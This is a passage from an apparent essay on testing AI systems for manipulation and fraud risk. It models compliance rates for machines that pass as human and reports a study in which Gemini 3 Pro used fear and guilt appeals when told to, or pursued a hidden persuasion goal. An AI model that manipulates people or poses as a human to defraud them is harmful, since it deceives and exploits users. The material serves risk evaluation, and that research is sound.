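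Dennett's remedy would therefore help against frauds that need a disguise, but it would leave much of a machine's political influence intact. Labels might reduce that influence more outside experiments, where people can ignore a chatbot as soon as they see what it is, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required every participant to exchange at least two rounds of messages.

### When to include a test of resemblance

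Suppose a machine makes the same request to many people. Let w be the share who take it for a person, a the share of those people who comply, and b the share who comply among people who recognise it as a machine. The overall rate of compliance is

wa + (1 − w)b.

The table uses invented figures for three machines.

| Machine | a | b | Compliance if 30 percent are fooled | Compliance if 90 percent are fooled |
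|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled fraudster | 40 percent | 0 | 12 percent | 36 percent |
| Clumsy fraudster | 5 percent | 0 | 1.5 percent | 4.5 percent |
| Political campaigner | 40 percent | 40 percent | 40 percent | 40 percent |

The two fraudsters pass for human equally often, but one is eight times as successful. A better disguise makes both more dangerous but doesn't help the campaigner. Tests of danger should therefore include resemblance to humans when a is much larger than b, as it probably is for romance fraud or for a machine posing as a relative in trouble.

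Evaluators should estimate w with people who haven't been warned about a machine, over a period as long as the real fraud would take. To estimate a and b, they should choose at random who is told the truth, because comparing people who guessed differently can mislead. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, participants who thought they were facing an AI agreed more with their opponent, but perhaps they suspected an AI because the arguments were good.

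Counting a model's manipulative tactics does not measure their effect on people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, 30 percent of the model's replies contained tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt when it was told to use them, compared with 9 percent when it was given only a hidden goal. Yet it was about equally successful at changing minds in both cases. Results also differed between politics, finance and health, and Indian participants often responded differently from British and American ones, so a test of political persuasion in Britain is a poor guide to investment fraud in India.

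Even a well-matched test can't reproduce the harm, because researchers can't ethically let a machine take someone's savings. They have to use harmless apps, invented investments and small bonuses instead, and people who agree to install a free app might still refuse to send money.
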